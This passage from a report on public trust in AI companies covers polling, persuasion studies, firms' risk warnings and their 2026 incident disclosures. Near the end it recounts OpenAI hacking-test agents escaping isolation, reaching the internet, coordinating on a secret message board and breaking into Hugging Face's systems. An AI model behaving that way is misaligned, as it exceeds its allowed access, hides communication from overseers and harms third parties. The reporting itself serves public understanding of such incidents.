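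Comparisons between countries also suggest that general trust matters. Morning Consult's tracking of 28 countries shows trust in ChatGPT exceeding distrust by 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but by only 11 in Britain, 7 in Australia and 3 in Canada. OpenAI offers much the same product everywhere, so its own conduct cannot explain such large differences. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

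Trust in government varies in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a 2025 Ipsos survey that asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Across the 22 countries in both surveys, trust in the government to regulate AI correlates with trust in ChatGPT at about 0.68.

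People in some countries may be more willing to trust large institutions, public or private. Enthusiasm for AI could also raise both figures, since people who expect great benefits from it may think well of everyone involved. In poorer countries, online surveys tend to reach educated city-dwellers, which probably exaggerates the gap with richer countries. Still, the American figures are not typical. In the same Ipsos survey, 48% of people across all the countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

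### Trust and perceived AI risk

In the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted AI companies more saw less danger in AI, as the trust heuristic predicts. But much of this link, a correlation of −0.39, may come from people's general opinion of AI. Trust in the companies correlated at 0.67 with trust in AI systems themselves, such as chatbots and robots, and trust in the systems correlated at −0.43 with perceived risk. The formula for partial correlations, used earlier for GM food, gives the link that remains among people who trust AI systems equally:

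(−0.39 − 0.67 × −0.43) ÷ √((1 − 0.67²) × (1 − 0.43²)) = −0.15

Trust in the companies then accounts for only about 2% of the variation in perceived risk, instead of 15%. The same calculation reduces the correlation between trust in government and perceived risk from −0.31 to −0.06. The associationist view would predict roughly this, because people who like AI would both see little danger in it and think well of its makers. But the calculation may remove too much. If some people trust a chatbot because they trust the company behind it, the result leaves out part of the company's real influence.

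Bullock and colleagues also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning certain kinds of advanced AI, including AI smarter than humans. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower support was among people whose trust or perceived risk was one standard deviation higher than that of otherwise similar people.

| One standard deviation more | Support for slowing AI | The same, at equal perceived risk | Support for bans | The same, at equal perceived risk |
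|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

Perceived risk predicted support for both policies much better than any kind of trust did. So someone who distrusts AI companies but sees little danger in AI would not be especially likely to want a ban.

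On a single question about trust in governments, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust either tend to oppose a slowdown. More trust in government went with slightly more support (+0.09 on the same question) only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and systems.

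Bullock and colleagues say their data, which come from a single survey, could not test cause and effect. They adjusted for age, income, education and politics, but a generally pessimistic person might distrust companies and expect harm for reasons the survey did not measure. The answers also date from mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and many people were still forming opinions.

### Whether AI companies inherited distrust from social media

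Some observers think that the behaviour of social media companies has made the public trust AI companies less. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, spoke of cynicism about companies "building AI on top of a platform that already Americans don't trust". TND's *Americans grow wary of AI in social media, express deepening distrust*, which quotes Gerzema, reports that Meta, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance had lower trust scores than OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia.

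Those scores suggest that a social media company's reputation carries over to its AI work. They do not show that it also harms companies that did not start in social media, such as OpenAI. Morning Consult's figures for March and April 2026 allow a rough comparison. The last column excludes people who gave no opinion.

| AI brand | Trust | Distrust | Distrust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
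| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 37% | 16% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 42% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 55% |

Most distrust of OpenAI does not seem to have spread from social media. If it had, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, should have been trusted much less than OpenAI, but it was trusted only slightly less. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no social network, was trusted less than either. Google and Microsoft were trusted most, although they own YouTube and LinkedIn. Elon Musk's company xAI, which had taken over the social network X, was trusted least, but many people may have been judging Musk.

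AI companies with no social media past also differ in reputation. In the Harris Poll's yearly reputation ranking of the 100 most visible companies in America, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). The exact places are uncertain because the poll collected only about 325 ratings of each company, all from people who said they knew it (The Harris Poll, 2026). Politics may explain part of the gap. Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from 1 point in 2024, but the two groups differed by only 1 point on Anthropic.

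Social media may still have affected trust in a way that comparisons between brands would not show. In Morning Consult's May survey, 39% of adults complained that people had used AI companies' products to spread misinformation or fake content, making this the most common complaint about the companies. Critics had said the same about social media for years. People may have learned from social media that technology companies release products before anyone understands the harm, which would lower trust in every AI company at once.

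If AI companies have inherited distrust from older technology companies, they have not inherited all of it. Distrust exceeded trust by 23 points for social media platforms, 18 for large technology companies and 14 for AI companies. To measure the carryover properly, researchers would have to survey the same people from before ChatGPT's release onward and check whether those who had already lost trust in Facebook were quicker to distrust OpenAI.

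### Jobs, motives and foresight

People's experience with social media is a poor explanation for changes in trust since 2025, because most of them had already learned what they would from it by then. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, according to Gallup. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Young people who expect AI to make it harder to start a career have an obvious reason to resent the businesses adopting it.

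Fear of job loss may well have contributed to the recent fall in trust among young adults, but it does not explain who distrusts AI companies in general. In Anthropic's survey, job loss was the most common fear, shared by 64% of respondents, and people with more education worried about it more. Yet Morning Consult found that people with a college degree trusted AI brands more than those without one, by about 18 points to 8. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026, while trust in AI-generated information hardly changed.

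Some people may fear for their jobs because they believe what AI companies say about how capable their products are, so worry about jobs does not imply disbelief in those claims.

Suspicion of the companies' motives is more directly relevant to safety claims. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler, so many people must have seen both selfish and helpful motives.

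In their 2023 survey, Bullock and colleagues asked whether the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, put safety over profits. The average answer implies that people who said no outnumbered those who said yes by about 27 percentage points. A company that puts profit first has a reason to call a dangerous model safe, so anyone who thinks AI companies put profit first should discount their assurances. But people may also distrust these companies because they already dislike AI.

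Even a company with good motives may not know what its technology will do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study that asked a national sample of Americans to judge scientists on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. People rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general. The difference came mainly from prudence, because people thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though AI became a more ordinary part of life.

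Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found similar worries when they surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*: 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, although 51.7% also expected valuable ones. Sjöberg had found the same kind of belief about other technologies more than two decades earlier, and a reputation for honesty does little to weaken it.

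General distrust of institutions probably explains much of the public's low trust in AI companies. Suspicion of their motives and doubts about their foresight better explain why people would doubt a safety claim in particular. The case that distrust has carried over from social media companies is weaker, except for AI companies that run social networks themselves.

### Whether one AI system's failure discredits the others

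An AI company's reputation may also suffer from mistakes by its competitors. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in public services. Participants learned that an AI system or a person had made a mistake, for instance in awarding government benefits, and then judged how likely a different system or person was to fail. They generalized more from one AI system to another than from one person to another. The researchers call this "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

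That belief is often reasonable, because two AI products may run on the same underlying model and share its faults, while two civil servants trained in different offices will usually make different mistakes. People are mistaken only when they assume that systems are more alike than they are.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's or human's immoral behaviour affects opinions of the whole group. In one experiment, 720 people read about the conduct of either a chatbot or a human assistant. Bad conduct lowered their opinion of all chatbots or all human assistants about equally. In another experiment, with 684 people, the researchers gave the wrongdoer a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. This time, bad conduct still affected opinions of AIs in general, but not of humans in general.

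Giving its product a distinctive name may therefore not be enough to protect an AI company from blame for someone else's system. But both studies measured opinions of AI systems soon after people read a short account, and did not test whether a failure at one company makes people less willing to believe another company's safety claim.

Polls suggest that people distinguish between AI companies they know. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Morning Consult's net trust score rose by 6 points for Gemini and fell by 5.5 for xAI. Seven of the ten leading brands lost trust that year. This could be because distrust of some companies spread to others, or because a shared cause, such as fear for jobs, lowered trust across the industry.

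The effect is probably greatest for companies that people know little about. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad news about GM food had the most disproportionate effect on people without firm views, and 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in spring 2026. When such people hear a safety claim from Anthropic, they may judge it largely by a failure at a better-known competitor.

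## How AI companies' own warnings are received

Nuclear operators and food ministers mostly told the public that their products were safe. AI companies do the same, but their leaders also warn that the technology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's prospectus for its first public share sale, in November 2026, mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

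People who follow the industry disagree about whether AI companies harm their own interests by warning about the dangers of their technology. These warnings look like statements against interest, which one might expect listeners to believe even from a company they distrust.

### Why admissions persuade

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams ran the classic experiment on statements against interest in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an argument about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. People can therefore believe a speaker with a bad reputation if they can see what the speaker stands to lose.

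In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Eagly, Wood and Chaiken had participants read a political speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech was more persuasive when it conflicted with what participants had learned about the speaker or the audience, for instance when someone with ties to business was addressing supporters of business. The researchers distinguished two suspicions that such a surprise can remove: that the speaker is saying what suits the occasion (*reporting bias*), and that the speaker's background has produced a one-sided view (*knowledge bias*).

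An AI company's warning can raise suspicions of both reporting bias and knowledge bias. A chief executive raising money may exaggerate the product's power. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, many of them from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People with that background might sincerely warn about a system that was not very dangerous. Proof of their sincerity would remove the suspicion of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias.

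### When a warning is also an advertisement

Suppose a listener again starts with a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the company warned about 10% of dangerous systems and only 1% of safe ones, so a warning raised the chance of danger to 71%. Those figures assumed that warnings hurt the company. Suppose instead that they attract investors, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and that the company therefore also warns about 8% of safe systems:

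(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.02 ÷ 0.084 = 24%

The same warning now raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger by only 4 percentage points. The middle row of the table is for a listener who thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely.

| What the listener believes | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings hurt the company | 10% | 1% | 71% |
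| Either could be true | 10% | 4.5% | 36% |
| Warnings attract investors | 10% | 8% | 24% |

Two people who agree about the technology can hear the same warning and reasonably reach very different estimates of the danger, because they disagree about the company's motives. But even the most suspicious listener in the table should not lower their estimate after hearing the warning, because the company's gain from calling its product dangerous is only a reason to ignore what it says.

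As with assurances, the figure could also describe an honest company, in this case one whose staff are too quick to see danger.

### Candour or advertising

Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called AI leaders' bleak predictions "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", with a little ego, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accuses leading AI companies of comparing their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He also warns against frightening governments into laws that hold back competing products, such as open-source models. Ng has his own interest in a less fearful public, since his company teaches people to use AI.

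Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes the related charge that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She thinks the company has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do.

Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say the warnings reflect genuine concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that it is safer for a careful company to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, than to let less careful competitors build it first. Someone who believed this could sincerely warn about AI while racing to develop it. But the argument is also very convenient for the head of an AI company, so Amodei's use of it is weak evidence of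 his motives.

The extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus did little to deter investors. The company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This does not show that the warning attracted investors, because a company with some of the world's best AI models might have raised as much without mentioning extinction. The warning is also weak evidence of candour, since companies list every serious risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

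Warnings may do the companies more harm among voters. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a public movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. If alarming talk strengthens such a movement, a warning that helps one company raise money could still hurt the industry. Ng thinks the talk has already done real damage to trust in AI.

Many warnings are probably both sincere and useful to the company. The ability that makes a model dangerous is often the ability that customers want. For example, a company that says its model is very good at breaking into computers is both warning about a danger and advertising what the model can do.

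### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software.

Holding a product back should be more convincing than talking about its dangers, because the company gives up sales. Suppose a company would hold back 10% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. With the same 20% starting chance that a model is dangerous, the decision to hold it back would raise that chance to 56%. Anthropic's sacrifice was limited, however, because on 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the one it held back, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Holding the first model back also brought the company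 a great deal of attention.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI at the time, so people who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to discount Anthropic's warning about Mythos.

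The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. At the earlier rate of progress, reaching that level would have taken about seven months longer. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic was therefore right about the more worrying ability, since finding a flaw is just as useful to someone who wants to fix it.

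This review should have changed the mind of anyone who had dismissed the warning as pure advertising. It showed that Anthropic had been largely right about a specific danger, which is a reason for confidence. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a company interested only in advertising would also have been glad to describe a real ability.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos is a poor test of whether the company would admit something embarrassing, because saying a model is too good at hacking flatters its makers, unlike saying they cannot reliably control it. People who believed the warning would still need separate evidence before relying on Anthropic to report a failure of its own safeguards.

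### The autumn calls for a slowdown

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and chief executives of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

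The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said the most advanced American models were dangerous, and they wanted government regulation and independent tests before release. Several experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were hoping to sell shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which carried the agency's story.

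Some critics thought the companies were warning about the wrong dangers, while others thought there was little to warn about. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI to kill people. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for fearmongering. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

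The companies defended their sincerity by pointing to their actions. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which makes it harder to explain those calls as a tactic for selling shares. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

A pause by one company is better evidence of sincerity than a call for everyone to slow down. If all companies slow down together, today's leaders keep their lead, but a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. Outsiders would still need to know how long OpenAI's pause lasted and what the company gave up, because it could have had other reasons to pause.

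Coxon's warning is more clearly a statement against interest, since he left his job to make it. Like Pusztai's warning about GM potatoes, it is good evidence that the speaker was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right. ABC News reports that the companies used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious industry leaders. If that worked, his sacrifice may have made their warnings more believable too, although they had given up much less.

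### A promise that gave warnings a price

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more capable models. The company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not show that the risks were under control.

Anthropic's old commitment made its warnings more credible, because admitting a serious danger could force the company to stop work, and it would hardly risk that for publicity. Without the commitment, the company risks much less by issuing a warning, so listeners have less reason to believe it. But a rule of this kind also makes assurances of safety less credible, because a company that must stop when it finds a danger has a strong motive not to find one. Outside testers can reduce that problem because they have less to lose from bad news.

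Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, listed the policy change among nine ways Anthropic's conduct conflicted with its warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Other items include deals for $500 billion of computing power and the fact that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Calvin also listed a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

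Amodei replied at length. He called the computing deals and the use of Claude in research ordinary business that had begun before the call for a slowdown, and he defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. Then he gave a list of his own, of acts that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost:

- support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, at a time when AI regulation was politically unpopular
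- strong filters against the use of its models to make biological weapons
- the delayed release of Mythos
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- a clash with the US Department of War over military uses of Claude

Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each act. Mowshowitz agrees that the acts were costly and does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he suspects that other considerations, which the public could not see, forced Anthropic to act in several cases. If so, those acts are weaker evidence than they appear of what Anthropic would do when it has a choice.

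The draft bill is the best evidence for the view that Anthropic's warnings are a bid for favourable rules. According to Mowshowitz, it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. SB 53 is the best evidence against that view. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the law than California eventually passed, which would be odd if the company wanted only to weaken regulation. However, large companies can often bear the cost of rules more easily than small competitors, so support for a strict law could still be self-interested.

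### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a wide range of public figures accused the company of using its warnings to gain power. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized their declaration, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

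More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, by Hiscott and Hendrycks' count. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, whose institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

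Agreement between opponents is usually good evidence, because they are unlikely to share a bias. But these signatories may have agreed for incompatible reasons. The text allows someone who wants AI development to stop to sign because Anthropic weakened its promises to pause, and someone who wants it to go faster to sign because Anthropic lobbies for regulation. Some signatories also run or have founded other AI companies, and many others are mathematicians, philosophers or novelists with no inside knowledge of Anthropic.

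Many of the signatories believe Anthropic's warning but distrust the company. Their complaint makes sense only if self-improving AI is dangerous, since otherwise it would hardly matter who built it first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The warning has made such people see AI as more dangerous, but it hasn't made them find the company more credible.

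The organizers recognize that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but they singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. Warnings can therefore hurt a company, since they expose it to a charge of hypocrisy that a silent competitor avoids. This is bad for the public, because any company that warns and keeps building faces the charge whether or not its warning is true, and the easiest way to avoid it is to say nothing.

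Anthropic defended its approach in general terms when Nolan reported on the dispute ten days later. A spokesperson said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson added that Anthropic remained true to this vision. This explains why a worried company might want to lead the field, but it does not answer the specific charges about weakened pledges and lobbying. Amodei had addressed some of those charges in his reply to Calvin in October.

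### Who can deliver the warning

The most relevant test of how ordinary Americans react to these warnings is a set of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women listened to a script about AI risk and used dials to record their reactions.

In the July round of dial tests, the script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The account had a sizable persuasive effect on both groups, and participants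 no longer dismissed future catastrophes as implausible scaremongering.

It makes sense that a real incident would persuade people who distrust the messenger, because they can draw their own conclusion from it without first deciding whether Altman is sincere. But most of the listeners had never heard of the break-in, so they still had to trust Engagious' account of it.

The comparison between the two rounds is weak evidence. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually far too small to represent liberals or conservatives. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, any of which could have helped. In August it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one about dehumanization. The July result also does not show which of the three men put conservatives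 off, or whether a scientist would have done better.

People may also have doubted the warnings because of their subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, describes a test of messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. Most of the researchers work for campaigning organizations and wanted to know what would mobilize people, so a message could have done badly even if people believed it.

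In the July focus groups, participants supported six specific policies, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. An AI company that wants regulation may therefore not need to convince the public that its product could kill everyone.

An experiment from late 2025 suggests that changing the messenger sometimes makes no difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans short favourable or unfavourable texts about AI's effects on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The table, from *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), shows how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's.

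| Text about AI and the environment | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered much more than its source. Of the many other outcomes the researchers measured, the source made a significant difference to only one, people's interest in a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance.

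The messenger may still matter in other cases. In this experiment the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger stood to gain from being believed, whereas people mainly suspect that AI companies do. The texts were also about electricity use and emissions, and people may react quite differently to a claim about human extinction.

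In the same experiment, people who read the unfavourable text also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points, whereas the favourable text produced no significant change. This resembles the asymmetry Slovic found in reactions to nuclear news. But the unfavourable text dealt with AI broadly and the favourable one mostly with saving energy in buildings, so the difference may have come from the texts' content.

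Polling on Musk shows that people asked about a warning can easily end up judging the person who gave it. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies collected spoken, open-ended answers from 1,087 adults in spring 2026. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. The warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage them. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about.

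The poll measured only whether people trusted Musk to manage the danger, so it cannot show how many believed his warning or whether they would have believed it more readily from someone else. A person can believe the warning and still not want him in charge. Opinions of Musk were also unusually strong in both directions, so reactions to him are a poor guide to how people receive warnings from less famous executives.

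The pollsters found a warmer reaction when they told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted the company. Respondents across party lines praised the refusal, and some treated the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. One would expect this if people respect a visible sacrifice more than a speech. But the question described the refusal favourably and asked about AI in war, so it is uncertain how far the goodwill would extend to Anthropic's claims about the safety of its models.

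A Chinese experiment from April 2026 comes closest to the direct test that the polls lack. In Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 635 adults each viewed a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The experiment randomly varied whether the risk was visible or invisible and whether the post was attributed to an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants rated the credibility of the information, their fear of AI and their trust in AI.

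Zhang's description of the data covers the design but gives no findings, so it does not show whether people believed AI companies less than the other sources. With about 106 readers per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two sources, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The results might also not apply in the United States, where people are far less optimistic about AI than in China.

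## What happened when AI companies reported their own incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted to losing control of their AI models. Such an admission is much less flattering to a company than a warning that its model is too good at hacking. Older experiments on confession and apology give some idea of how people might respond, although they were about defendants, job applicants and ordinary companies.

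### Confessing before anyone else tells

Psychologists use the term *stealing thunder* for revealing a damaging fact about oneself before someone else does. Williams and colleagues tested the tactic on mock jurors in 1993. Some jurors heard incriminating evidence from the defence, some heard it from the prosecution, and some did not hear it. When the defence revealed the evidence first, jurors found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict. *Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) applied the idea to organisations in a crisis and found that those that broke the bad news themselves were more credible.

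The benefit of self-reporting seems to depend on reputation. In *Softening the blow* (2014), bad news did considerably less damage to companies with a poor reputation when they revealed it themselves than when a third party did. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who revealed it. Since most people think poorly of AI companies as a group, those companies may have more to gain from reporting their own incidents than a well-liked manufacturer would.

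However, *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that the tactic worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People who already suspect AI companies of using safety as publicity may be very aware of that intent. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and suggested that culture may matter too.

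These studies mainly compare confession with exposure. A real company can also keep quiet, and if nobody finds out, it loses no trust. According to *How to tell the crisis*, organisations often hesitate to confess because they fear the social and legal consequences.

### Failures of competence and failures of honesty

The best response to an accusation depends on the alleged wrong. *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments in which participants judged a job candidate accused of misconduct in an earlier accounting job. Some participants heard that the candidate had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that the candidate had broken them deliberately. The candidate then either apologised or denied responsibility.

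An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but worse when the accusation was dishonesty. A likely reason is that capable people sometimes make mistakes and can learn from them, whereas people take a single deliberate deception as a sign of bad character. Apologising for a deception also confirms that it happened. But when evidence of guilt came out later, candidates who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

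*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which refusing to comment was a poor response to either kind of accusation. Like an apology, silence does not dispel the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the accused will do better.

These findings conflict with the advice of crisis communication specialists, who have generally recommended apologising (Fuoli et al., *Denial outperforms apology*). The experiments also differ greatly from a real corporate scandal. Participants judged a stranger once, soon after hearing a short story, and knew whether the accusation concerned incompetence or dishonesty. When an AI company fails, people often disagree about which of the two was responsible.

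### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The public learned about this in stages:

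| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had shared a secret message board, and the trouble had begun in May |
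| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A separate investigation of the agents' behaviour |

The attack was already public when OpenAI revealed who was behind it, but OpenAI did so quickly once it knew. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

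The first statement, from OpenAI (2026), left out a good deal. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but not how long that had taken. It thanked Hugging Face without apologising. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had described a materially different route into its systems. Within days, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman called for more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way.

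The later disclosures were more damaging. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that in late May one of the company's teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant. The company's technical report conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response.

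Cruise left the worst part of its accident out of its reports until officials found out, whereas OpenAI published most of these embarrassing details itself. At least one came out in the press first, however. By 28 July, people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters that OpenAI had failed to notice the hack while it was happening, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's full account came four weeks later. Judging by the research on stealing thunder, OpenAI would have done better to admit this failure in its first statement.

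### What METR found, and on what terms

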